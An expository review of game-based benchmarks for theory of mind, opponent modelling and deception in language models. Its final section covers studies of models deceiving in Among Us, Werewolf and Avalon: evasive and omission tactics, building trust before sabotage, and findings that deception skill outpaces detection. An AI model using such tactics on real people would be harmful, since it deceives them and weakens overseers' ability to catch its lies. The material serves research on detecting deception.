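Games can test both a model's answers and its actions. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a word game because it requires no arithmetic, maps or long memory, any of which can make a model fail even if it reasons well about other players.

Alice and Bob are partners who share four secret keywords in a fixed order, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Eve, their opponent, doesn't know the keywords. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits from 1 to 4 and gives one hint per digit. For 2-3-4, she might say "bass, Zeus, takeoff" to point to jazz, thunder and plane. Bob and Eve guess the code independently, and then everyone sees the guesses and the real code.

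Eve wins if she guesses two codes or if Bob gets two wrong. Alice and Bob win if neither happens within eight turns. Eve's task gets easier as the hints accumulate, because once "lightning" and "Zeus" have both stood for 3, another hint about storms probably does too. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob can decode because he knows the keywords, but that Eve can't work out from the earlier hints. Bob can also benefit from considering what Alice thinks Eve has worked out, which is a second-order attribution.

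Lupu and colleagues used the game to recreate two experiments on children. In the Smarties task, by Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington, a child sees a Smarties box and learns that it contains pencils. The experimenter then asks what the child thought was in the box before opening it, and what another child who hasn't looked inside would think. Young children often answer "pencils" to both.

In Decrypto, keywords replace the pencils. Decrypto asks the model playing Eve to guess the four keywords. A separate prompt reveals the keywords and asks what Eve thought they were before the reveal. Another reveals them and asks what a second interceptor would have thought they were beforehand. Decrypto counts only turns on which Eve's original guess was wrong.

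The question about Eve's own earlier guess tests what psychologists call representational change, or recognising that one's own belief has changed. The question about the second interceptor tests whether the model can attribute a false belief to someone else. On both questions, the model earns a "weak" pass for any answer except the real keywords and a "strong" pass for repeating Eve's original guess.

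The other experiment comes from Jean Piaget, who asked children what a model of three mountains would look like from another position. In Decrypto, after Alice has given her hints, the researchers ask her to predict Eve's guess. This tests perspective taking, because Alice knows the keywords and has to imagine how the game looks to someone who doesn't.

Most models did well by the weak standard, with Llama 3.1-70B slightly ahead of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, both of which reasoned before answering. No model exceeded 10% by the strong standard. That standard is severe because the model can't see its original guess when it answers the later questions, so it has to guess the same four words again. A model could fail because its guesses vary, even if it understands that the second interceptor doesn't know the actual words.

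The perspective-taking results are harder to excuse. Eve guessed about 52% of the codes, but every model except Llama predicted that she would guess nearly all of them. They did so even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Reminding the models that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. If they really expected Eve to guess the code, they should have chosen different hints.

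Llama was nevertheless less accurate than the others at predicting Eve's guesses. This measure is misleading because a model that always names the real code will predict Eve's guess correctly whenever she guesses the code, which is about 52% of the time, without using any information about her point of view.

Lupu and colleagues conclude that newer reasoning models are significantly worse at these tasks than older ones. The evidence is strong for perspective taking but weaker for the Smarties questions, where the gap was small and the questions differed between models because each was asked about its own mistakes. The conclusion also relies heavily on one older model. The version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference repeats the conclusion and compares the models' shortcomings to those of children under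 five.

The newer models were better at the game itself. The researchers recorded ten games by pairs of human players, then replayed them with different models as Eve. The human pairs won 47% of the replays against Llama 3.1-70B but only 20% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Someone who saw only those results would have concluded that Claude understood the other players better.

Later work suggests that the decline was not a general trend. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models independently try to choose the same answer, while varying what each knew about the other's information. Two friends who each have to name a meeting place without talking might both choose the café where they first met, but only if each is confident that the other remembers it. Only the most advanced models handled all the conditions. The rest often treated private information as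 shared, much as the models playing Alice in Decrypto failed to account for the fact that Eve couldn't see the keywords.

### Beliefs as probabilities and the Brier score

A careful player in a hidden-role game is rarely certain, so instead of asking for a name, researchers can ask for a probability, such as a 70% chance that a particular player is the impostor. They can score this elicited belief with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts.

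For n players, let p_i be the probability that the agent gives to player i being the impostor, and let o_i be 1 if that player is the impostor and 0 otherwise. The score is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − o_i)².

Suppose an agent gives three players probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is the impostor. The errors are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the score, which is the mean of their squares, is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.047. Lower scores are better. An agent that gave each player a probability of one third would score 0.222, and one that was certain of the wrong player would score 0.667. Some researchers add up the squares without dividing by the number of players, which would turn 0.047 into 0.14, so scores from different benchmarks may not be comparable.

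An agent gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs. If it believes the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and reports them, it can expect an average score of about 0.153. If it instead claims to be certain of the first player, it will score 0 when right and 0.667 when wrong, for a worse expected score of 0.2. Counting correct names would treat the two answers alike. Researchers need to average over many games, because in a single game a sensible estimate can score badly and a rash one well.

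A program can read probabilities from the model's output instead of asking the agent for numbers, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the model has to complete the sentence "The impostor is player", the program can compare the probabilities of "1", "2" and "3". These may differ from the numbers the model would generate if asked, and companies that sell access to their models often withhold the probabilities.

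An agent that saw the murder can answer "Who is the impostor?" without considering what anyone else believes, so a good Brier score on that question is not necessarily evidence of belief attribution. "Whom does Carla suspect?" is a more direct test, but the correct answer depends on what Carla believes, so the researchers also have to question Carla and trust her answer.

Identifying the impostor doesn't guarantee a win either, since a player also has to persuade the others. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 games in which three players receive the same word and a fourth receives a related one. The players describe their words and vote on who has the different word. Models that were better at spotting the impostor tended to have better results (correlation of about 0.61). But the study covered only nine models, and a correlation that strong could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.17).

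### Memorised tests, rule knowledge and intrusive questions

Newly written questions stay out of the training data only for a while. ToMBench's stories were new in 2024, but by the time OmniToM reused them, models could have been trained on them, though not on the lists of beliefs that OmniToM added. Even new stories may resemble old ones closely enough for a model to answer correctly using a pattern learned from the old ones.

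Games are harder to memorise. Decrypto's 680 keywords make more than 8.8 billion sets of four, and Alice can choose almost any hint. The game also provides a small test of whether training on theory-of-mind material carries over to play. ExploreToM-8B, a version of Llama 3.1-8B with extra training on such material, guessed an average of 4.0 codes as Eve in the ten replayed human games, compared with 6.3 for the original Llama. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the extra training showed no sign of helping.

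A model can also answer some belief questions from the rules alone. In Avalon, it can answer "Does Merlin know who the evil players are?" from the rulebook, but it has to follow the conversation to answer "Whom do the evil players suspect of being Merlin?" A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question may give a high belief score to a model that only knows the rules.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model may fail a question about beliefs only because it misunderstands the rules. Lupu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B could not make sense of the perspective-taking prompt, so its answers would not have measured its theory of mind. Designers can guard against both mistakes by scoring questions about the rules separately and checking belief scores only for models that pass them. The rules questions would serve the same purpose as the control questions about where Sally's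 marble is.

Another option is to use a role in which success depends mostly on one inference. In Avalon, an evil player called the Assassin makes the final guess at Merlin's identity. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes training models in a single role, using rewards from the games they played. Of the four roles, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. The paper's explanation is that much of the Assassin's reward depends on identifying Merlin, while a player in another role can reason well and still lose for many other reasons. However, the Assassin might have improved by learning how Merlin usually talks rather than by working out what a particular player knows.

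Finally, asking a player about its beliefs can change them. Wagner and colleagues' point that a question reveals the need to think about other minds applies even more strongly during a game. A player that has just estimated everyone's chances of being the impostor may vote more carefully than it otherwise would. If the question and answer stay in the model's context (the text it reads before its next move), the benchmark partly measures the effect of its own questions.

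Lupu and colleagues avoid this by leaving the questions and answers out of the context for later turns. Mirakhor's Among Us test needs a similar precaution. But an answer kept separate from the game in this way may not reflect the reasoning behind the player's move, since the player might not have considered anyone's beliefs until asked. Researchers can at least measure how much the questions affect the votes by running the same games with and without them.

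## Opponent modelling: predicting a particular player and adapting to it

A benchmark can score three parts of opponent modelling separately: inferring what the opponent wants or how it tends to behave, predicting its next move, and choosing a good reply. An agent can do well at one part and badly at another.

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%. A win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so an agent that always plays paper scores 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 a round on average. Always playing rock scores 0, and always playing scissors scores −0.4.

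To score what the agent has inferred, the tester compares its estimates with how often the opponent actually plays each move. Suppose the opponent plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. If the agent estimates 50%, 30% and 20%, its errors are 10, 10 and 0 percentage points, and its root mean squared error is about 0.08. To score prediction, the tester measures the share of moves the agent predicts correctly. The best possible accuracy is 60%, which the agent gets by always predicting rock.

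The usual measure of the reply is regret, the difference between what the best policy would have earned against this opponent and what the agent did earn. Over T rounds, the average is

Regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r*_t − r_t),

where r*_t is the best policy's reward in round t and r_t is the agent's. Random play earns 0 on average, so an agent that correctly names rock as the likeliest move but plays at random has a regret of 0.4. The agent with the slightly wrong estimate would still choose paper, and its regret would be 0.

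Albrecht and Stone's survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), groups opponent-modelling methods by what they are designed to reconstruct. Policy reconstruction predicts an opponent's actions, for example by counting how often it takes each one in a given situation. Type-based reasoning starts from a list of possible kinds of opponent and finds the best fit. Plan recognition infers the goal behind a series of actions, and recursive reasoning considers what the opponent thinks about the agent. The survey also covers group modelling and implicit modelling, in which an agent adapts to others without describing them separately.

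### Literal and functional theory of mind

EnactToM and *DialToM* (2026) both use the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind from Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues' *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025). In games, literal theory of mind means predicting what another player will do, and functional theory of mind means adapting to it.

They argue that psychologists need only test people's literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another player will do, because people act on their predictions. Someone who realises that an opponent always plays rock will start playing paper. A language model may correctly predict the opponent's move when asked but ignore that prediction when choosing its own.

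To show this, Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. One prompt asked the model for its move and another asked it to predict the partner's. The researchers also calculated the regret of an imaginary player that always made the best reply to the model's predictions. Random play has a regret of 1 in this experiment.

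| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Llama-2 70B predicted almost every move but played hardly better than chance. The program in the last row just keeps a table of what has happened after each pair of moves and tries options it hasn't tested.

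Giving the model its own prediction before it moved did not solve the problem. Mixtral's predictions were 92% correct in that condition, but its regret was still 0.643. By contrast, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that a reminder helped with a similar gap in SimpleToM. Reminding Llama-3.1-8B of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%.

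Riemer and colleagues then told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, what its partner was about to do. The model's regret was 0.238, and the best variant of this prompt reduced it to 0.103, still worse than the learning program. This model therefore had difficulty choosing the reply. But a wrong reply to a known move costs 1 or 2 points, so a regret of 0.238 means that the model chose wrongly in at most a quarter of the rounds, which is far from random play.

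The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers asked for the predictions. The figures in the table come from a format close to ordinary text completion, which suits prediction. When they posed the same task to Mixtral as a question, its accuracy fell to 59.6%, and when they asked it to reason first, it fell to 33.5%, which is about chance. With reasoning, Mixtral played better than it would have by following its own predictions (a regret of 0.648 instead of 0.998). The experiment therefore shows that a model's moves can be inconsistent with its predictions, but not that models have a fixed amount of knowledge that they fail to use.

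### Partners that respond, and newer models

The same paper includes one model trained to reason at length, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Against partners that always made the same move, its regret was 0.074, slightly better than the learning program's. However, it predicted only 63.7% of their moves. Following those predictions would have given a regret of 0.544, so a benchmark that scored only predictions would have underrated the model.

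The model did much worse against some partners that responded to its earlier moves, as in "tit for tat". In rock-paper-scissors, its regret was 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the learning program. In the prisoner's dilemma, its regret was 4.789, compared with 0.248 for the program, even though the model predicted 88.9% of the partner's choices. Regrets aren't comparable between games because the payoffs differ. In Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one, the model did better than the program, with a regret of 0.045 compared with 0.468.

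An agent can predict a responsive partner's next move and still score badly, because its reply affects what the partner does later. One example is a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the MindGames payoffs, against a partner that cooperates first and then copies the agent's last choice. An agent that always defects earns 5 points once and 1 point 99 times, for a total of 104. One that cooperates until the last round and then defects earns 302. The agent that always defects can predict every move its partner makes from the second round on and still have a regret of almost 2 points a round.

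Newer models are much better at rock-paper-scissors. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 scripted bots. The conditions closely matched those of an earlier study with 411 people. Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat the opponent's last move. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's play and countered them.

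Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 beat the fixed-rule bots more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, got worse as the games went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't use a long history. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex fixed-rule bot, and win rates were mostly lower against the bots that adapted.

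The finding that language models can't exploit even a very simple opponent is therefore out of date for strong models. It is still unclear whether their predictions match their play, because the players in this study only had to choose moves. Wang and colleagues instead used an automated system to search for short programs that reproduced each player's choices. The program for people counted how often the opponent played each move. The Gemini programs also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the GPT 5.1 program kept an even larger table. This suggests that the models won more because they tracked more detailed patterns, but a program can imitate a player's choices without working the way the player does.

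### Opponents whose type the tester knows

All these experiments use scripted opponents, which are programs whose rules the tester has written or chosen. The tester knows the opponent's type (the hidden characteristics that determine its behaviour) and can check the agent's guesses against it. The tester can also calculate the best reply, which is usually impossible when the opponent is another language model. Every agent can face the same opponents, so differences in their results don't come from some agents facing easier ones.

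A script can be as simple as a table of probabilities. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) has 19 strategies for rock-paper-scissors, including always playing rock, mixing two moves equally, and copying the other player's last move. The model watches instead of playing, so the test measures inference separately from the choice of a reply. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) uses a similar list but adds strategies that depend on the other player's last two moves, so a model can't identify these strategies just by counting single moves.

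Scripts can also represent recursive reasoning. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), people and models play rock-paper-scissors against a program set to one of three levels of reasoning about its opponent. A low-level player might respond to the opponent's habits, while a higher-level player responds to the reply it expects. The researchers renamed the moves for the language models because models tend to favour familiar labels such as "Rock" or "1" whatever the opponent does.

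### Recovering preferences from offers

Negotiation is a harder test of inference because the opponent may want several things at once. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, tested whether models could recover a negotiator's preferences from its offers alone. The researchers, from Özyegin University and Delft University of Technology, represented the value of an offer o as

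U(o) = Σ W_i × V_i(o),

where W_i is the importance of issue i and V_i(o) is how much the negotiator likes what the offer contains on that issue. Suppose a traveller gives destination a weight of 0.7 and accommodation a weight of 0.3, and rates Paris 1 and a hostel 0.2. A hostel in Paris is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

Four scripted negotiators played 60 sessions of up to 20 rounds on five subjects, such as buying a car or planning a holiday. Eight language models read the offers and estimated every weight and rating. Kuru and colleagues used these estimates to calculate the value of every possible deal. They then compared the results with the true values, using root mean squared error for the size of the values and rank correlation for their order.

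They also tested two older counting methods. Both assume that a negotiator gives way last on what matters most, so they give more weight to an issue that stays the same from one offer to the next. They give higher ratings to options that appear more often.

Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models generally outperform these methods, but their ranking results are less favourable to language models. Averaged over the five subjects, the simpler counting method has a rank correlation of 0.78, and the best language model, O4 Mini, has 0.76. The counting method leads only because of one subject, Island, on which it scored 0.90. Language models compare better on error size, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 0.17 and the better counting method 0.20. Ranking matters more than error size to a negotiator who only needs to know which of two deals the other side prefers.

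The prompt also helped the models a good deal by telling them that early offers reflect a negotiator's ideals and that issues which rarely change are important, the same assumptions the counting methods use. The test therefore partly measures how well models apply rules they have been given. It measures only inference, because the models never negotiate.

### Separating the causes of a poor deal

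*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores both inference and play. It treats haggling over a price as a Bayesian game, in which players have private characteristics and can only assign probabilities to each other's. The tested model plays the buyer or the seller against a scripted counterpart, which has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Formulas determine the counterpart's offers and when it accepts or walks away. GPT-5.2 puts these decisions into words but can't change them.

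If a seller will accept no less than $60 and a buyer will pay up to $100, they have a surplus of $40 to divide. A buyer who gets a price of $70 has captured $30 of it, a share of 0.75. The benchmark reports this share along with how often the model closes a possible deal, how often it agrees to a deal that should be impossible, and how often it breaks the rules. In each round, the model also outputs its beliefs about the counterpart's price limit, urgency and stance. The belief error averages the errors for price limit and urgency with a Brier score for stance.

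Thirteen models each played 1,800 negotiations. All except GPT-4o mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so the deal rate barely distinguishes them. Their shares of the surplus varied much more, from 0.52 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models with more accurate beliefs did not reliably get more of the surplus, and the rank correlation between the two across all 13 models is only about 0.36. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error but only the ninth-highest surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest belief error and the fifth-highest surplus.

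Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the counterpart's messages revealed about its stance. All 13 models captured less of the surplus when the messages revealed more, although the difference was clear for only nine. The researchers think friendly messages led the models to concede too much. The stronger models' beliefs did not become more accurate over ten rounds, and some became less accurate.

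To find out why a model falls short of the best policy, the researchers repeated games with extra information. In one version, they gave the model the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's type. In another, they told it the type. Any improvement from the probabilities points to poor inference. The further improvement from knowing the type shows how much uncertainty about the type reduces performance, and any remaining gap shows a failure to act on full information.

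For GPT-4o mini, failure to act accounted for 98% of the gap, so better guesses about the counterpart would hardly have helped. For Claude Opus 4.6, inference accounted for 18%, uncertainty for 53% and failure to act for 29%. The uncertainty share is not entirely due to a weakness in the model, because even a perfect reasoner would not know the counterpart's type for certain from its offers and messages. Revealing the type therefore gives the model an advantage that no real negotiator has.

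### Writing down a partner's traits

If poor inference is holding a model back, making it infer more carefully should improve its play. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested this by having models rate their partners on four traits related to warmth, such as trustworthiness, and four related to competence, such as reliability. The model scores each trait from 1 to 7 with a line of evidence, and reads these notes before its next decision.

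In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small model, played 50-round games with scripted partners. A partner's warmth was its probability of choosing to cooperate, and its competence was its probability of carrying out its choice successfully. One of the games was Stag Hunt, in which two players do best by cooperating but each can take a smaller reward alone, so the right choice depends on the partner.

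The researchers scored inference and play separately, using F1 for both. In Stag Hunt, the notes raised the score for judging whether a partner was cooperative from 0.52 to 0.81, and the score for making the best choice from 0.20 to 0.75. The shortfall from the best possible earnings shrank from 65% to 15%. The model in the comparison condition also reasoned about the history before choosing, so that reasoning alone does not explain the improvement.

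A second experiment suggests that the content of the notes matters. In Werewolf, GPT-4o mini scored 25.3 without notes, 29.5 with its own notes and 36.5 with notes written by Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o mini's notes tended to describe everyone in vague, positive terms, while Qwen's distinguished more sharply between players. Players with high ratings for maliciousness were more likely to be voted out later.

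These results seem to conflict with TERMS-Bench, where even perfect probabilities helped some models very little. This is possibly because the models in TERMS-Bench were already stating their beliefs every round, so an instruction to consider the counterpart would add less. Choosing whether to cooperate is also simpler than choosing a price. Abdurahman and colleagues' two main models are small, and larger ones may already consider the counterpart without being prompted. Stable notes can also make an agent slower to adapt when a partner suddenly changes, and Albrecht and Stone's survey lists changing behaviour among the field's open problems.

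### Fixed policies, artificial opponents and small pools

An agent can sometimes do well without any model of its opponent. Random play in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against any opponent. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a language model that was helped to randomise but could not see earlier moves scored close to zero against bots that could see them and tried to exploit its patterns. In TERMS-Bench, three simple programs all beat GPT-4o mini. With each offer, they conceded a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their limit.

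Riemer and colleagues accept that an AI agent should aim for such safe play when every player is a capable AI, though some game theorists would say it should always do so. They point out that people and weaker agents make mistakes that a good partner or opponent should respond to. Safe play gains nothing from those mistakes, and regret measures that loss.

An agent can still have low regret without adapting if one policy suits every opponent in the test. To check for this, Riemer and colleagues propose taking the best reply to one opponent and playing it against another from the same pool. For example, if three opponents always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, the best reply to the first is paper. Its regret is 0 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors. The average regret of 1 shows that the task requires adaptation.

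Part of their own experiment fails this check. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply both to a partner that always cooperates and to one that always defects, so a program that always defects would have no regret. Llama-3 70B had a regret of 0.892 in that condition when it reasoned before choosing, which may reflect willingness to cooperate more than inability to model its partner. Adding partners that reward cooperation would fix the test.

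Scripted opponents are also simpler than people, who get bored, change their minds and notice when someone is exploiting them. Failing against a very simple opponent is therefore more informative than succeeding. Zhang and colleagues made their negotiations more realistic by using price data for 831 Amazon products, and the ranking of 11 models hardly changed (rank correlation of 0.90). But the counterpart still followed the same formulas, so this does not show that the ranking would hold against people. With human opponents, the best reply is usually unknown, so testers have to compare earnings instead of regret.

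Small pools also let developers train a model on the opponents it will face. Riemer and colleagues concede that a model trained this way would easily solve their games. It could learn to recognise 19 published strategies without getting better at understanding an unfamiliar player. Testers can make this harder by keeping some strategies secret until the final test, or by generating new opponents each time. Zhang and colleagues draw the counterpart's price limit, urgency and stance at random, but its behaviour always follows one of six presets.

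## Deception: scoring the liar separately from the detector

Suppose an impostor in Among Us kills a player in the Electrical room, and at the next meeting the others ask where he was. Researchers can score him by whether he goes on to win, whether what he said was false, or whether the others suspect him less after hearing it. These scores can differ. If he says "I was near Storage, but I didn't see much" and the others eject someone else over an unrelated quarrel, he may win without saying anything false or changing anyone's mind about him.

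### Wins in the deceiving role

The simplest method is to count wins as the deceiver. In *Hoodwinked* (2023), one player tries to kill the others before they find a key and escape from a house, and the survivors vote on whom to banish. More advanced models were more effective killers in 18 of 24 pairwise comparisons. *Hoodwinked* tentatively attributes this to better lying in the discussions.

But an impostor's results also depend on how it moves and when it kills. In the 640 games of *Among Them* (2025), GPT-4o pretended to do tasks in 76% of its rounds as impostor, and its games often reached the round limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku pretended in 28% of its rounds and was the most successful impostor, winning 51.3% of its games in that role. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most successful crewmate, winning 80.0% of its games in that role.

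Golechha and Garriga-Alonso give each model two ratings, a Deception Elo from its games as impostor and a Detection Elo from its games as crewmate. Both start at 1500. After each game, an impostor's rating changes as if it had played a single opponent with the crewmates' average rating.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors drawn from 18 models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elos than the rest, but smaller and older models were about as good at detection. The researchers conclude that frontier models are improving more at deception than at detection. If so, developers can't rely on new models to detect lies told by models of the same generation.

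The rules of the game weaken that conclusion. Impostors also win if 50 steps pass before the crewmates finish, so an impostor can raise its Deception Elo by doing nothing suspicious until time runs out. The teams also mixed different models, and a model was one of two impostors but one of five crewmates, so its own skill probably affected the result less when it was a crewmate. This would narrow the spread of Detection Elos even if the models differed as much in detection as in deception.

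Rating each model separately as a liar and as a detector is more informative than giving it one rating. Mirakhor had 37 pairs of models play Among Us, swapping which model played the crewmates and which played the impostors. In 26 pairs, the crewmates came out ahead whichever model played them, so a single rating per model can't describe the results.

Some public leaderboards now score the roles separately. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* does so for Werewolf. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes a similar contest in Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. Two models play each game twice, swapping sides. In May 2026, Clocktower Radio rated Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro almost equally, at 1747 and 1743. Kimi had won 76% of its games on the good side and 74% on the evil side, while MiMo had won 88% and 58%. They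 had played only 34 and 26 matches, though, so the 16-point gap between their results as evil could easily be chance.

### Counting false statements

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define lying as intentionally saying something factually incorrect, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead others for gain. A benchmark that counts false statements therefore measures lying rather than deception, and does so only if it separates lies from mistakes.

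*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates lies from mistakes by judging each statement against what the speaker knew at the time. A statement is true if it follows from the speaker's knowledge, false if it contradicts that knowledge, and neutral otherwise. A villager who wrongly guesses that Ben is a werewolf has made a neutral statement, while a werewolf who says "I'm the seer" has made a false one.

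They applied these labels to 2,360 remarks from videos of people playing a short form of Werewolf. Most remarks were neutral, including over 90% of questions. The checkable claims were mostly about the speaker's role or the evidence. When experienced players declared their roles, 51.6% of the declarations were false, compared with 18.9% among novices.

Because so many remarks are neutral, a poor lie detector can still score well overall. On the novices' games, Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 71.7% of all remarks correctly, but only 4.7% of those that were actually true or false.

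A deceiver can also mislead without lying. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 37 tactics from Avalon by how the speaker treats the truth. Speakers can share facts openly, shape the story by omission or emphasis, talk without caring whether they are right, or assert what they know to be false. Evil players can mislead in all four ways. For example, one might point out that Carla was on a mission that failed without mentioning that he was on it too. A count of falsehoods would catch only the assertions known to be false.

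Saad and colleagues also show that researchers can train and score detection without making the detector play to win. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on records of Avalon games to identify the evil players. On 25 new games, the best version matched Claude Opus 5.5 and beat GPT-5.6 Sol. But language models wrote most of the dialogue to fit tactics the researchers had assigned, so these games may not resemble ones in which players choose their own lies. The trained versions still outperformed the original Qwen3-8B on 20 games played by people.

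*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 in every role and found that outright lies were rare. Gemini classified the players' statements. Of those treated as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive, 2.2% were false and 0.7% concealed something. Gemini could not classify the rest. Vague statements were more common in games with more ejections, but none of the categories predicted who won.

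Counting evasive statements would catch more deception, but it would also misclassify some honest players as deceptive. Milkowski and Weninger's example of an evasive remark is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." A crewmate who was near Storage and saw nothing might say the same. Two human coders agreed on only 73% of a sample of 50 remarks, so people also find these categories hard to apply.

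Players can deceive without making a statement. In Avalon, for example, evil players can let the early missions succeed to win the others' trust. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 did this in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 at low effort. Twelve games is a small sample, and the tactic was slightly less common at high effort than at medium. *Lies We Can See* (2026) extends Among Us to a three-dimensional world in which impostors can mislead others through their behaviour as well as their words.

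### How AmongUs-X measures deception

Mirakhor's benchmark, AmongUs-X, scores deception by its effect on the listeners. It covers 21 models and 8,718 games, each with four or five crewmates and one or two impostors. All 21 models take part in the 1,920 self-play games. The other 6,798 games are cross-play among 20 of the models, with one model playing all the crewmates and another playing all the impostors.

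In each meeting, players first report where they were and what they saw, then question one another, and finally say how they mean to vote. Mirakhor questions every living player before anyone speaks and again just before the vote. Each player gives the probability that each of the others is an impostor and says how it intends to vote. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because there may be two impostors.

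For 11 models with publicly available weights, a program takes a second reading from the output probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Is this player the Impostor?"

The main measure, deceptive efficacy, is the average fall in crewmates' suspicion of an impostor during a meeting. If n crewmates answer both times, and b_j is the probability that crewmate j gives to this player being an impostor, then

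Deceptive efficacy = (1/n) × Σ (b_j before − b_j after).

Suppose three crewmates begin with suspicions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and all end at 0.3. Suspicion falls by 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the efficacy is 0.1. If all three ended at 0.6 instead, the efficacy would be −0.2. A negative score means the impostor left the meeting under more suspicion than before.

Deceptive efficacy is one of eight metrics:

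| Metric | How Mirakhor calculates it |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | The Brier score of a player's suspicions; "detection skill" is 1 minus this score |
| Deceptive efficacy | The average fall in crewmates' suspicion of an impostor |
| Social influence | How far the other players' voting intentions shift during the meeting, from 0 to 1 |
| Belief volatility | How far one player's own suspicions shift, from 0 to 1 |
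| Intra-faction consensus | How closely one side agrees on whom to vote for, with 1 for complete agreement |
| Alibi grounding | The number of rooms a player both claimed and visited, divided by the number it claimed or visited |
| Zero-shot coordination | A combination of how widely one side spreads over the map and how far its members' location claims overlap |
| Objective viability | The harmonic mean of a player's progress towards its goal and how long it survives |

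An impostor who visited Admin and Electrical but claims to have been in Admin and Medbay has an alibi grounding of 1/3, because only one of the three rooms is on both lists. For objective viability, an impostor's progress is the share of crewmates it has killed.

Social influence is the least convincing metric. It measures how much the other players' intentions changed during the meeting, but not whether the player being scored caused the change. A persuasive speaker and a nearly silent one can therefore get almost the same score in the same meeting.

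### Impostors who win without reducing suspicion

In self-play, every model had negative deceptive efficacy, ranging from −0.167 for Gemma-4-31B to −0.005 for a small DeepSeek model, a score too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. Impostors still won about 26% of the games, with win rates ranging from 6.5% for a single impostor against four crewmates to 54.4% for two. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing and surviving rather than by changing what the crewmates believe.

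For cross-play, Mirakhor calculates a crewmate rating and an impostor rating for each model from its win rate in that role. If the model wins a share p of its games, the rating is log(p / (1 − p)). Two other sets of ratings use Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill. The table gives the correlations between these ratings and the metrics:

| Rating method | Crewmate rating and detection skill | Impostor rating and deceptive efficacy | Impostor rating and objective viability |
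|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Models with higher crewmate ratings tended to be better at identifying impostors and at agreeing on whom to eject (the correlation with agreement was 0.83), but models with higher impostor ratings were hardly any better at reducing suspicion. This was true under every rating method tried, so Mirakhor argues that the problem affects any rating based only on wins and losses.

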